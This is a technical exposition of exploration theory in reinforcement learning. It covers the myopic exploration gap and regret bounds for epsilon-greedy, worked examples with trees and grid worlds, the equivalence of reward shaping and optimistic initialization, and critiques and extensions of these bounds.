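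Suppose the mean squared Bellman error of f under expl(f) is at most η at every step. Under π′ and π^f, the error can be larger by at most a factor of c, so the improvement V(π′) − V(π^f) is at most 2H√(cη). Dividing by √c gives α ≤ 2H√η. A suboptimal f with gap α must therefore have an error of at least α²/(4H²) under expl(f) at some step. If α is tiny, f can have almost no Bellman error on the agent's own data and still be suboptimal.

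The conditions must hold for every candidate f′ because the data the agent collects while following one estimate must also serve to test later ones. The condition on π^f ensures that the data cover the greedy policy itself. It has little effect under epsilon-greedy, since the agent takes the greedy action most of the time. It matters more for a softmax rule with a small β, which may almost never follow the greedy policy for a whole episode.

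### Finite problems

With a full table of values, F contains functions whose Bellman error is nonzero at just one state-action pair. The conditions then reduce to a comparison of occupancy measures, for every state x, action a and step h:

- μₕ^π′(x, a) ≤ c · μₕ^expl(f)(x, a)
- μₕ^π^f(x, a) ≤ c · μₕ^expl(f)(x, a)

In words, the exploration policy must visit everything that π′ and π^f visit, at least 1/c times as often. *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) connects this to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. The policies that meet the conditions are those whose value the agent can judge from data that expl(f) collects. The gap is large if one of them is clearly better than the greedy policy.

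Any value of c that satisfies the table version also satisfies the general version for every class. A class that treats many states alike can reduce the radius for a given π′ but cannot increase it.

In the arcade, only one policy beats the 0.6, namely going right twice for 0.75. The gap still depends on what the player believes about the room and on the noise rule:

| Player's estimates and noise rule | Chance per episode of pulling the right machine | Radius c | Gap α | 1/α² |
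|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left machine 0.5, right machine 0; epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 400 | 0.0075 | 17,800 |
| Left machine 0.5, right machine 0.55; epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 0.05 × 0.95 | 21 | 0.033 | 940 |
| Left machine 0.5, right machine 0; softmax, β = 5 | 0.38 × 0.076 | 35 | 0.025 | 1,550 |
| Left machine 0.5, right machine 0; no noise | 0 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

All four players go left at the counter, so they earn the same 0.6 when they act greedily. The second player would pull the better machine if chance took them into the room, so a single deviation is enough for them to find a better policy. Softmax does better than epsilon-greedy here because the estimates at the counter, 0.6 and 0.5, are close together. Without noise the gap is zero, and the player never learns that entering the room is better.

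A gap of zero can also mean that the greedy policy is already optimal, since no policy then improves on it. A small gap is a problem only when the policy earns much less reward than an optimal one.

Two bounds hold whenever the class contains Q⋆. The gap is at most the loss V(π⋆) − V(π^f), because c is at least 1. For epsilon-greedy, the gap is also at least (ε/A)^(H/2) times that loss, because each action has probability at least ε/A and an episode has H actions. The first arcade player's gap equals this lower bound, 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The corresponding bound on the radius c is (A/ε)^H. Corollary 1 in the paper misprints it as (ε/A)^H, which is less than 1 and so cannot bound c. The proof in the appendix has the correct form.

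### The binary tree

Dann and colleagues use a tree to show how much the gap depends on the rewards. An episode starts at the root, and the agent takes one of two branches at each state until it reaches a leaf in step H. With H = 11, there are ten turns and 1,024 leaves, one of which is the goal. If ε = 0.1, epsilon-greedy makes any given non-greedy turn with probability 0.05.

Suppose first that the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Let f be an estimate whose greedy policy makes the wrong turn at every state on the path to the goal. The only better policy is the one that reaches the goal, and the noisy policy gets there with probability 0.05^10, or about 10^−13, the same as in a deep sea ten rows deep. The radius is therefore about 10^13, and since the improvement is 1, 1/α² is also about 10^13. (The paper again prints this radius inverted, as (ε/2)^(H−1).)

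Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this calculation. If the only reward is a 1 at a single state-action pair, α is at most the square root of the probability that the noisy policy reaches that pair. So 1/α² is at least the average wait for the first success.

The figure of 10^13 applies to the worst estimate. If the estimate is wrong at only one of the ten turns, 1/α² is about 33. An agent that has no preferences and breaks ties at random finds the goal about once in 1,024 episodes. Even deep exploration needs about 500 episodes on average, because nothing in the tree indicates which leaf holds the reward. The rest of the 10^13 comes only from noise, which makes the estimate point the wrong way.

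Now suppose the agent instead receives 1/H for each correct turn while it is still on the path. The same estimate f is wrong at all ten turns, but many policies now beat its greedy policy. One makes the first turn correctly and then follows the greedy policy. The table compares policies that make the first k turns correctly.

| Right turns k | Improvement k/11 | Radius c | Improvement / √c |
|---|---|---|---|
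| 1 | 0.09 | 33 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 635 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 12,000 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^−7 |

The policy with one right turn determines the gap, although it earns a tenth as much as the best policy. Each further turn adds 1/11 to the improvement and multiplies the radius by about 19. After the agent learns the first turn, the same calculation applies to the next one, so the agent learns the path one turn at a time.

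The paper's formula, α = √ε/(H√2), gives 1/α² = 2,420. It omits the probability that the noise does not disturb the remaining ten actions of the episode, which is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. Including this factor raises 1/α² to about 4,000, in line with the first row of the table. The omission is harmless as long as ε is at most about 1/H, because the factor then stays above 1/e. With a fixed ε and a long horizon, the factor becomes exponentially small too.

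### Three grid worlds

Extra rewards along the way helped in the tree, and practitioners commonly expect dense rewards to make exploration easier. Three versions of a maze-like grid show when this is true. All three have the same optimal policy and give the agent H = 13 steps, just enough to reach the goal without a detour. Dann and colleagues do not specify the number of actions. The figures below assume four moves and ε = 0.1, so each non-greedy move has probability 1/40.

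In the sparse version, the only reward is a 1 at the goal. Many greedy policies always choose the wrong direction, and for these the paper gives a gap of ½(ε/A)^(H/2), where the factor ½ is not essential.

The helpful version has a breadcrumb reward every B steps along the shortest path, worth 1/(2H) the first time the agent reaches it. Every suboptimal policy misses at least one breadcrumb or the goal, and it can collect the next reward by changing at most B actions. The gap is therefore at least (1/(2H))(ε/A)^(B/2) for every suboptimal greedy policy.

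In the distracting version, the breadcrumbs lead to a corner away from the goal. Until the agent learns to collect them all, the gap is as large as in the helpful version. Once its greedy policy follows the whole trail, no small change to that policy increases the reward. Only the full path to the goal is better, and the gap falls to ½(ε/A)^(H/2).

| Grid world | 1/α² with B = 3 |
|---|---|
| Reward only at the goal | 3 × 10^21 |
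| Breadcrumbs towards the goal | at most 4 × 10^7 |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, before the agent follows the whole trail | at most 4 × 10^7 |
| Breadcrumbs away from the goal, afterwards | 3 × 10^21 |

As with the tree, the formulas leave out the probability that the noise doesn't change the other moves. For B = 3 this probability is about 0.46, and including it roughly doubles the figure of 4 × 10^7.

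The spacing of the breadcrumbs affects 1/α² more than their value does. Each extra step between breadcrumbs multiplies 1/α² by 40, from about 27,000 with a breadcrumb on every step to about a million with one on every second step. Halving the value of each breadcrumb multiplies it by only four.

The distracting grid can be harder for epsilon-greedy than the sparse one, even though the table gives them the same figure. In the sparse grid, an agent that has seen no reward and breaks ties at random takes about 4^13, or 67 million, episodes to find the goal, which matches the paper's order of A^H for this grid. In the distracting grid, as in the deep sea, the rewards favour the wrong moves. Dense reward helps epsilon-greedy only if every suboptimal policy has a better one within a few changed actions. A trail of rewards that leads away from the goal breaks this condition where the trail ends.

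### Why reward shaping leaves the gap unchanged

A designer might try to add helpful rewards without changing the task. The standard technique is potential-based reward shaping, introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The designer gives every state x a number Φ(x), called its potential, such as a guess at how close the state is to the goal. Each move from x to x′ earns an extra reward of Φ(x′) − Φ(x). The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount if it moves back.

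Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, so the extra reward adds up to Φ at the final state minus Φ at the start. All policies start in the same state, so if Φ is zero wherever the episode ends, shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example of what goes wrong when the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. One action ends the episode with a reward of 100 in a state with potential 10, and another ends it with a reward of 0 in a state with potential 1,000. With no discounting and a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 110 and 1,000, so the agent learns to take the worse action. The potential must also be zero in any state where a time limit cuts the episode off. If these conditions hold, shaping preserves the ordering of policies for any choice of potential. This is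 true even if the potential changes during training, so *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving the potential as the agent learns.

In a finite problem, rewards affect the gap only through the difference V(π′) − V(π^f). Occupancy measures depend on the transitions and the policies, which shaping does not change. The gap is therefore the same with and without shaping. This argument does not automatically extend to a restricted function class, because rewards also affect the Bellman errors there.

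This is puzzling, since shaping often speeds up learning in practice, and the tree example makes it more so. Suppose every state on the path to the goal has a potential of 1, except the root, and all other states have a potential of 0. (Dann and colleagues define the potential with the opposite sign, so theirs is −1 on the path.) The first correct turn then earns +1, every later correct turn earns 0, and leaving the path after the first step earns −1. At the goal, the reward of 1 and the loss of the potential cancel.

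An agent that maximized only the immediate reward would now act optimally at every state on the path. But all returns are unchanged, so 1/α² is still about 10^13 for an estimate that is wrong at all of those states.

### The role of the initial values

Fitted Q-iteration does not determine the values of actions that the agent has not tried, because any value for them fits the data equally well. Dann and colleagues compare two initial Q-tables for the shaped tree, one filled with 0 and one filled with −1.

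If the value estimates start at 0, the agent takes the first correct turn after about 20 episodes, even if its greedy choice at the root is wrong. It receives +1, and since the untried actions below still have value 0, it estimates the turn's value at 1 and takes it from then on. When it makes a wrong turn further down, it receives −1 and switches to the other action, which is still at 0 and is correct. Each such mistake takes about one episode to correct. With H = 11 and ε = 0.1, the agent learns the whole path in about 30 episodes on average.

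If the value estimates start at −1, the first right turn still earns +1, but the agent values the next state at −1, so its estimate for the turn is 0. A wrong turn further down earns −1, which is what the agent expected from the other action, so it has no reason to switch. The two actions stay tied at each of the remaining nine turns. The agent must guess all nine correctly in one episode, which takes at least 2^9 = 512 episodes on average. (The paper prints this number as (1/2)^(H−2) instead of 2^(H−2).) For H = 51, this start takes about 6 × 10^14 episodes, compared with a few hundred for the other.

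The two cases have the same noise rule, rewards and gap, but differ in whether an untried action looks better than one that has just failed. Making untried actions look better is called optimistic initialization, and it is the principle behind R-MAX and optimistic Q-learning. Initializing the value estimates at 0 is optimistic under the shaped rewards because a wrong turn is worth −1. It is pessimistic under the original rewards, where the right turns are worth 1, as it was in the combination lock.

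Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that the two methods are interchangeable in Q-learning. Suppose one agent receives shaping rewards, while another receives none but starts with Φ(x) added to every Q-value in state x. If both see the same experience, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount, so the second agent's values in state x always exceed the first's by Φ(x). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the two agents have the same action probabilities under greedy, epsilon-greedy or softmax selection.

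In the tree, shaping with initial values of 0 is equivalent to no shaping with initial values of 1 along the path and 0 elsewhere. The agent follows the path because failures return less than the path's initial values. Shaping with initial values of −1 is equivalent to no shaping with initial values of 0 along the path and −1 elsewhere. The path still has the higher initial values, but a wrong turn now returns 0, which is no worse than those values.

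### Choosing how optimistic to be

Initial Q-values matter even when the potential is perfect. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) trained agents on a 25 × 25 grid with the true optimal values as the potential, so the shaped reward was zero for optimal actions and negative for all others. Agents with Q-values initialized at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. An agent initialized at 0 converged fast but took much longer to become stable, and one initialized at 0.01 avoided that delay.

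If the initial value is too low, the agent gets stuck on whichever bad action it tried first, and if it is too high, the agent tries every action in every state, perhaps several times. By Müller and Kudenko's own reasoning, the initial value should be slightly below zero, so that an optimal action stands out as soon as the agent tries it. The published value of 0.01 may be missing a minus sign.

They also show how to get the effect without changing the initial values when a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential adds b to the reward of every move, except a move that ends the episode. With a suitable b, the first update raises the value of a move towards higher potential and lowers the value of a move away from it. The drawback is that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode, so the last move can bring a large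 bonus, which draws the agent to any ending, or a large penalty, which keeps it away from all of them.

Subtracting the same constant from every reward is simpler still. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that this is equivalent to optimistic initialization. When episodes have a fixed length, the subtraction lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays the same. But Müller and Kudenko point out that it can change the optimal policy when some actions end the episode early, because the agent may get a higher return by stopping sooner.

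Excess optimism also slows learning. Q-learning variants with guarantees often initialize their Q-tables above any return the agent could get. In one such algorithm, *ReversedQ* (2026) lowered the initial value at step h from 2(H − h + 1) to H − h + 1, the largest return still possible, and this change alone made a big difference in experiments.

Neural networks make optimism harder to maintain. According to *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020), when all rewards are positive, the usual network initialization gives outputs close to the lowest possible value. Starting with high outputs does not solve the problem, because training on familiar states can also lower the values of untried actions. The paper's method therefore leaves the network pessimistic and adds a separate bonus based on visit counts when the agent chooses an action and when it computes regression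 targets.

*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the counts with prediction errors. Several networks are trained to match fixed random functions, and the bonus for an action is proportional to the largest error among them. The errors are large for actions unlike any the agent has tried, which makes those actions attractive on the first visit. The bonus should shrink as data accumulate.

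## What the gap guarantees for epsilon-greedy learning

The myopic exploration gap describes a single value estimate, but a learning agent uses many over time. Dann and colleagues prove a bound on how many episodes the agent can spend on bad estimates. Before each episode, their agent fits its Q-values to all recorded data, then plays the greedy policy with added noise.

Let F′ be any set of candidate value functions, for example all those whose greedy policies lose more than 0.1 per episode. Write α for the smallest gap in this set and c for the largest radius. If the class F is realizable and complete, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent picks its estimate from F′ in at most this many of the first T episodes, up to a constant factor:

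(H²d / α²) · ln c · ln(N ln T / δ)

Here d is the Bellman-Eluder dimension of the set, and N measures the size of the class F. If F is infinite, N is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within 1/T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the agent has bad estimates in at most about H²d/α² episodes. The noise rule affects the bound only through α and c, so the theorem also covers softmax, Gaussian noise, and noise that pushes in the same direction for several steps.

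F′ must leave out every function whose greedy policy is optimal, because a gap of zero makes the bound infinite.

The theorem also gives a way to find a good policy. Let F′ contain all functions that lose more than λ. We run the agent for twice as many episodes as the bound allows for F′ and return the greedy policy from a randomly chosen episode. At least half of the episodes have greedy policies within λ of the optimum, so this succeeds with probability of about one half or more.

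### The Bellman-Eluder dimension

Each policy the agent plays tests the candidate value functions by revealing their average Bellman error along that policy's path. A test is new if some candidate has almost no average error under every earlier policy but a clearly larger one under the current policy. The Bellman-Eluder dimension is the length of the longest possible sequence of new tests.

In the formal definition, a policy π is independent of π₁, …, πₙ at scale η if some candidate f satisfies both conditions:

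- √( Σᵢ (E[ℰₕf] under πᵢ)² ) ≤ η
- |E[ℰₕf] under π| > η

The dimension d is the length of the longest sequence of greedy policies in which each policy is independent of those before it, at one common scale of at least 1/√T. If this length differs between steps h, d is the largest value.

In the arcade, the second step has two states with two actions each, so a greedy player always ends up at one of four state-action pairs. With a full table, a candidate can be wrong at any one pair and right at the other three, so each pair is a new test. A fifth test would repeat an earlier one, so d = 4. In any finite problem, d is at most about the number of state-action pairs.

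A restricted class can need far fewer tests. Suppose the average Bellman error of every candidate under every policy is the inner product of two vectors with k entries, one depending on the policy and the other on the candidate. If the agent has played k policies with linearly independent vectors, every other policy's vector is a linear combination of those k, so a candidate whose average Bellman error is zero under those k policies has zero error under every policy. Jin and colleagues prove that d is at most about k here, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the number of states.

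GOLF needs about H²d·log|F|/λ² episodes to come within λ of the optimum, with the same d, and the bound for random noise replaces 1/λ² with (ln c)/α². In the arcade, the greedy player loses 0.15, and 1/0.15² is about 44. For the worst gap in the previous section's table, leaving out the player without noise, 1/α² is about 17,800. This is larger by a factor of 400, which equals the radius c. But the agent with random noise avoids GOLF's computationally demanding optimistic search.

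### How the proof works

The proof measures the total improvement that the agent misses in its bad episodes. The gap gives a lower bound on this total, and the quality of the regression gives an upper bound.

1. Start with the errors on recorded data. Least squares picks a function that fits at least as well as the true Bellman backup of the next step's estimate, which completeness puts in the class. With high probability, it follows that the squared Bellman error of the current estimate, summed over the noisy policies of all earlier episodes, is at most some number L. This L is of order ln(N ln T/δ), so it barely grows with the number of episodes.
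2. Sort the functions in F′ by radius, with one group for radii from 1 to e, one for radii from e to e², and so on. This takes about ln c groups. Now take a single group with radius about c, and let n be the number of episodes in which the agent uses it.
3. In each of these episodes, some policy π′ attains the maximum in the definition of the gap. By that definition it improves on the greedy policy by at least α√c, so the total improvement over the n episodes is at least nα√c.
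4. Each improvement is also at most the sum of the estimate's Bellman errors along the paths of the greedy policy and of π′. The data come from the noisy policies, but the radius extends the guarantee to both of these policies at the price of a factor c. For the current estimate, the squared average errors under the policies π′ of earlier episodes in the group therefore sum to at most cL, and the same holds for the earlier greedy policies.
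5. The current policy can still reveal an error that all earlier ones missed, but d limits how often this happens. At each step h, the errors along one kind of path add up to at most about √(dcLn) over the n episodes. With H steps and two kinds of path, the total improvement is at most about 2H√(dcLn).
6. Comparing the two bounds gives nα√c ≤ 2H√(dcLn), so n is at most about 4H²dL/α². Adding up the groups contributes the factor ln c.

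The sorting in step 2 allows c to cancel. Step 3 uses the radius of the current estimate, while step 4 uses the radii of earlier ones. If these radii differed by a factor of a million, that factor would stay in the result. For epsilon-greedy, the penalty for sorting is small, because ln c is at most H·ln(A/ε), or 33 for H = 11, A = 2 and ε = 0.1.

The result is a reliable guide to how learning time scales, but it can greatly overestimate the time itself. In the tree that gives a reward of 1/H for each correct turn, with H = 11 and ε = 0.1, 1/α² is about 4,000. The 1,024 leaves have two actions each, so d is about 2,000, and H²d/α² is about a billion episodes before constants and logarithms. An agent that starts with all estimates at zero tries the correct turn about once in 20 visits, and one try is enough to learn it, so it learns all ten turns in about 250 episodes on average, or fewer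 if some of its first guesses are right. For a full table, ln N is also large, because it grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

### A problem that needs this many episodes

Dann and colleagues also construct problems in which epsilon-greedy needs on the order of S/α² episodes, where S is the number of states. The basic version has two states, good and bad, and the agent starts in the good one. Action 1 keeps it there, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode.

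An agent that chooses action 1 in each of the first m steps receives a reward of 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise. Every other action during those steps gives a reward of 1/(8m), both when the agent leaves the good state and afterwards. An agent that leaves at once receives 1/8 in total, which is 1/4 below the average of 3/8 for staying.

The agent starts with one recorded sample of every state-action pair, so the default values of untried actions have no effect. With probability 5/8, its sample of the big reward is 0. Staying then looks worse than leaving at every step, and only another sample of the big reward can change the estimates, since everything else is deterministic. To get one, the agent must choose action 1 against its greedy policy m times in a row, which happens with probability (ε/A)^m per episode. The gap α is ¼(ε/A)^(m/2), so the average wait of (A/ε)^m episodes equals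 1/(16α²).

The full construction gets the factor S by using S/2 copies of this problem and starting each episode in a random one. Learning in one copy doesn't help the agent in another, so it has to wait for a lucky episode in each of many copies.

The theorem contains a misprint in the range of gaps it covers. As printed, it states that a suitable problem exists for every target gap v between 1 and c̄(ε/A)^(H/2), where c̄ = 3√3/32, or about 0.16. This range is empty because its upper end is below 0.16. The appendix repeats the misprint, but its construction gives the correct range. It sets m to 2·log(v/c̄), with the logarithm to base ε/A, rounded up to a whole number. Since m must lie between 1 and H, the correct range is c̄(ε/A)^(H/2) ≤ v < c̄. For H = 11, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the theorem covers gaps from about 10^−8 up to 0.16.

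The lower bound rules out any guarantee for epsilon-greedy that depends only on S, A, H and d. With these fixed, raising m from 1 to 11 increases the average wait from 20 episodes to 2 × 10^14. By contrast, GOLF's guarantee depends only on such quantities and the size of the class. The lower bound also shows that no general bound can improve the 1/α² dependence.

Some problems with a small gap can still be learned quickly. The shaped tree has the same tiny gap as the unshaped one, yet an agent that starts its estimates at 0 learns it in about 30 episodes. The upper bound has to hold for all default values, including unhelpful ones. Dann and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis of finite problems would have to make the default values explicit.

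### Regret and the best ε

Regret is the loss from the greedy policies plus the loss from random actions, and the latter is at most εHT. A larger ε increases the loss from random actions but shortens the time the agent spends on bad greedy policies.

How quickly that time shrinks depends on how many deviations separate a bad policy from a better one. Suppose every function whose greedy policy loses λ has a gap of at least (ε/A)^(k/2)·λ, up to a constant. Then k is roughly the number of random actions in a row that the agent needs to discover its mistake, and it never has to exceed H.

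By the main theorem, the agent then uses policies that lose between λ and 2λ in at most about H²d(A/ε)^k/λ² episodes. These cost a total of about H²d(A/ε)^k/λ, which grows as λ shrinks. On the other hand, policies that lose less than λ cost at most λT altogether. The two amounts are equal when λ = H√(d(A/ε)^k/T), and both are then H√(d(A/ε)^k·T). The factor ln c, which can grow with H, adds a little more. Without the remaining logarithms, including the one for the size of the class, the theorem reads:

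Reg(T) ≤ εHT + √( k·H³·d·(A/ε)^k·T )

The two terms balance at

ε = ( k·H·d·A^k / T )^(1/(k+2))

and the regret then grows as T^((k+1)/(k+2)).

In some problems, actions affect the reward but not the next state. The best policy may then differ from the greedy one at every step of the episode, yet k is still 1. The radius depends on how often two policies visit each state-action pair at each step. Since all policies visit the same states equally often, the noisy policy reaches every pair at least ε/A times as often as any other policy. The regret grows as T^(2/3), as it does for epsilon-greedy in a bandit.

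For the grid with a breadcrumb every B steps, Dann and colleagues get a better rate than k = B would give. Every suboptimal policy there misses a reward of at least 1/(2H), so no policy is only slightly bad and the agent needs no separate treatment of small losses. They add εHT to H²d/α² directly, with d equal to the number of state-action pairs SA:

Reg(T) ≤ εHT + S·A^(1+B)·H⁴ / ε^B, up to constants and logarithms

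The best ε is about A(SH³/T)^(1/(B+1)), and the regret grows as T^(B/(B+1)). The regret therefore grows as √T with a breadcrumb on every step and as T^(3/4) with one on every third step. The constants are large, though. With 50 cells, four actions, H = 13 and B = 3, the bound falls below the trivial value T only after about 8 × 10^11 episodes.

In the worst case, k equals H and the regret grows as T^((H+1)/(H+2)). Epsilon-greedy therefore eventually learns any problem that meets the assumptions, including the deep sea, but the guarantee is of little practical use. In a tree with H = 11, the formula for the best ε gives a value below 1 only when T exceeds about 5 × 10^8, and it gives 0.1 only when T reaches about 5 × 10^21.

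The table compares the different powers of T. Its last column gives the number of episodes it takes for the average loss to fall to 0.1 if the power of T is the only factor.

| Method and problem | Regret grows as | Episodes until the average loss is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOLF, any problem with a small d | T^(1/2) | 100 |
| Epsilon-greedy, actions do not affect the next state | T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, breadcrumb on every third step | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
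| Epsilon-greedy, worst case with H = 11 | T^(12/13) | 10^13 |

These rates also assume that the designer knows k. If the designer tunes ε for k = 1, so that it shrinks as T^(−1/3), but the true value is 2, the bound grows as T^(5/6) instead of the achievable T^(3/4). If the true value is 3, the bound is proportional to T and guarantees nothing. Overestimating k is safer. With ε tuned for k = 3 and a true value of 1, the bound grows as T^(4/5), which is faster than T^(2/3) but still slower than T.

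Choosing ε is easier when only the final greedy policy matters, because reward lost to random moves during training can be ignored. If the agent must make k particular moves by chance and follow its greedy policy on the other H − k, the ε that makes this most likely is (k/H)·A/(A − 1), or 1 if that is smaller. For three moves out of 13 with four actions, this is 0.31. The agent then makes the right combination of moves about once in 30,000 episodes, compared with once in 140,000 for ε = 0.1.

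### What the bounds assume

The analysis keeps ε fixed, and the best value depends on the total number of episodes T. Practitioners usually start with a large ε and lower it during training, but Dann and colleagues leave decreasing schedules to future work. When T is unknown, a standard workaround is to run the agent in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and restart learning in each block with the ε that suits its length. This increases the regret bound by only a constant factor, though discarding the data from earlier blocks is wasteful in practice.

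Step 1 of the proof uses completeness. Without it, the best available fit can have a large Bellman error on the recorded data, and more data of the same kind won't remove that error. This failure is unrelated to exploration, and GOLF's proof also assumes completeness.

The most serious practical limit is that hardly anyone can compute the gap. The theorem depends on the smallest gap among all bad estimates, and calculating even one gap requires the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. Dann and colleagues write that the exact value is hard to find even with these probabilities, so they work with bounds in special cases. The gap helps explain why epsilon-greedy succeeds or fails in a problem we already understand, but practitioners can't use it to predict how long training will take.

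### The charge that the bound is vacuous

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, call the gap-based bounds impractical and often vacuous, meaning no better than the worst case. They study 155 deterministic problems from common benchmarks and support this criticism with a small example.

In the example, a policy that always goes left earns H, the highest possible return, and one that always goes right earns H − 1. The theory doesn't rule out the agent settling on always going right, and no mixture of the two policies improves on that, so only a complete switch to going left helps. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that 1/α² is about A^H, as large as the worst case. For epsilon-greedy, 1/α² is even larger, because A^H describes an agent that acts completely at random. With returns scaled to at most 1, H = 11, A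 = 2 and ε = 0.1, it is about 2.5 × 10^16. An algorithm that compares the immediate rewards of the actions at each step solves the problem in about H²A = 242 steps.

The example is correct, but its force depends partly on how success is defined. Laidlaw and colleagues define sample complexity as the time until an algorithm has at least an even chance of returning an exactly optimal policy. Always going right loses only 1/H of the return. If we accept a 2% loss when H = 100, we can leave this policy out of F′, and its tiny gap no longer affects the bound. Accepting a small loss doesn't help when the agent gets stuck on a policy that misses most of the reward, as it does in the grid whose breadcrumbs lead away from the goal.

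Another reply is that the bound is bad in such problems because epsilon-greedy can perform badly in them. Dann and colleagues point out that a problem can be trivial for one-step planning and still mislead epsilon-greedy, if distracting rewards lie just beyond the first step. In their lower-bound problem, the agent is misled in this way with probability 5/8. But the theory gives no way to tell how likely this is in a given problem. The bound counts every bad estimate in the class in full, even one that the agent would almost never adopt.

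Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in practice. They left the gap out of their experiments because they found no easy way to calculate it for an arbitrary environment. So their claim that the bound is *often* vacuous rests on how common distracting rewards are, not on computed gaps. Their objection about usefulness is stronger, because a bound that nobody can evaluate on 155 fully known problems is hard to test against experience.

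### Neural networks

The theorem allows neural networks in principle, but d is hard to bound for them. Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022), in *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ϵ-Greedy Exploration*, note that the Eluder dimension is at least exponential even for two-layer networks. The Bellman-Eluder dimension can be smaller, since it depends only on average errors along greedy policies, but no general result shows that it is.

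Liu and colleagues avoid both dimensions by assuming that the target functions are smooth. The smoothness, s, describes how gently the Q-function varies with its p inputs. Liu and colleagues analyse an algorithm modelled on deep Q-networks (DQN), which trains a neural network to predict Q-values and explores with epsilon-greedy. Before each episode, their agent draws a random batch of past transitions and fits a network to them at every step h. They take k from the regret theorem of Dann and colleagues and call it the "myopic" level of the problem.

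Their regret bound grows as T raised to the power 1 − 2s/((2s + p)(k + 2)). For very smooth functions, the power approaches (k+1)/(k+2), the same as before. The bound is worse for rougher functions and for more inputs. With k = 1 and s = p, the power is 7/9, compared with 2/3 for very smooth functions. For two-layer networks and a different class of target functions, they get the power (2k+3)/(2k+4), which is 5/6 for k = 1 and does not depend on the number of inputs.

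The main advance is that the two-layer result requires a network width of only about √T for T episodes, or about 1,000 units for a million episodes. An earlier analysis, which treated networks as nearly linear functions of their parameters, required a width of at least order T^13.

The result relies on stronger assumptions about exploration than about the network. The proof requires a positive probability that the agent has visited every state-action pair at every step. Taken literally, this is possible only with finitely many states, although the setting allows infinitely many. Liu and colleagues also treat the transitions in each batch as independent, even though each policy depends on data from earlier batches. Like Dann and colleagues, they assume that training finds the exact minimum. They replace completeness with the stronger condition that the Bellman backup of any bounded function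 is smooth. In the bound, k reflects how well the noise covers the environment. The theorems allow any k from 1 to H, so the regret grows more slowly than T even in the worst case, though a large k brings the exponent close to 1.

### Learning from a single stream of experience

Coverage is harder to guarantee when the agent cannot restart. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, study finite problems in which the agent learns from one endless stream of experience, with later rewards discounted. Their survey shows how much earlier results depend on assumptions about the policies the algorithm passes through.

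Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself instead of learning values first. Adding random actions directly to these methods gives a sample complexity of order 1/λ⁴, and carefully scheduling the random actions improves this to 1/λ². But the bound then also contains a factor for the difficulty of reaching all states. This factor depends on every policy the algorithm uses and can be arbitrarily large.

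For a method related to Q-learning, the corresponding factor is of order 1/q^b, where q is the smallest probability that any of the agent's policies gives to an action and b is a constant of at least 2. Epsilon-greedy guarantees that q is at least ε/A. If ε has to shrink in proportion to the target accuracy λ, the total grows as 1/λ^(2+b). The regret theorem of Dann and colleagues leads to a similar expression. Regret of order T^((k+1)/(k+2)) means that the average loss falls to λ after about 1/λ^(k+2) episodes, so k plays the same role as b. In both cases, the agent needs more data because its noise has to be small enough to be harmless.

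Ju and Lan replace the condition on intermediate policies with the condition that the problem has an optimal policy that explores sufficiently. Their method, a form of policy mirror descent, uses the data to determine how long to collect experience before each policy update. It reaches a sample complexity of order 1/λ² without requiring the user to set parameters from knowledge of the environment. In their experiments, it used between 34 and 485 times fewer samples per policy evaluation than methods that estimate how quickly the environment forgets its starting state.

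The new condition is easier to interpret than the gap, but it excludes the hardest exploration problems. In the deep sea problem with a treasure, the optimal policy visits only the diagonal and leaves most of the grid unexplored.

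## Environments in which random or greedy action is provably enough

Some simple properties of an environment guarantee that random actions provide enough exploration, and people can often recognise these properties from a description of the task, without calculating a myopic exploration gap. In a few cases, the agent can always act greedily.

### Covering length

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, study an agent that acts uniformly at random for a fixed number of steps and greedily from then on, which is epsilon-greedy with an ε that drops from 1 to 0. The agent uses Q-learning on a single stream of experience without restarts.

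Rewards have no effect on where this agent goes while it explores, so only the transitions matter. Liu and Brunskill summarise the transitions by the covering length L, the number of steps the agent needs, from any starting state, to have at least a one-half probability of trying every action in every state. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003 that Q-learning needs a number of steps that grows roughly as L^4.3 if the step size on the n-th try of a state-action pair is about n^(−0.77). A polynomial covering length therefore gives a polynomial learning time.

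Two properties of the random walk bound L. The stationary distribution φ(s) is the share of time that the walk spends in state s in the long run. The other property, κ, is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the walk's Laplacian, a matrix built from the transition probabilities. It is small when the walk rarely crosses from one large part of the environment to another. The covering length is at most

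8A · ln(4SA) · k · Σₛ 1/φ(s), where k = 2 ln(2/φ_min) / ln(2/(2 − κ)) + 1

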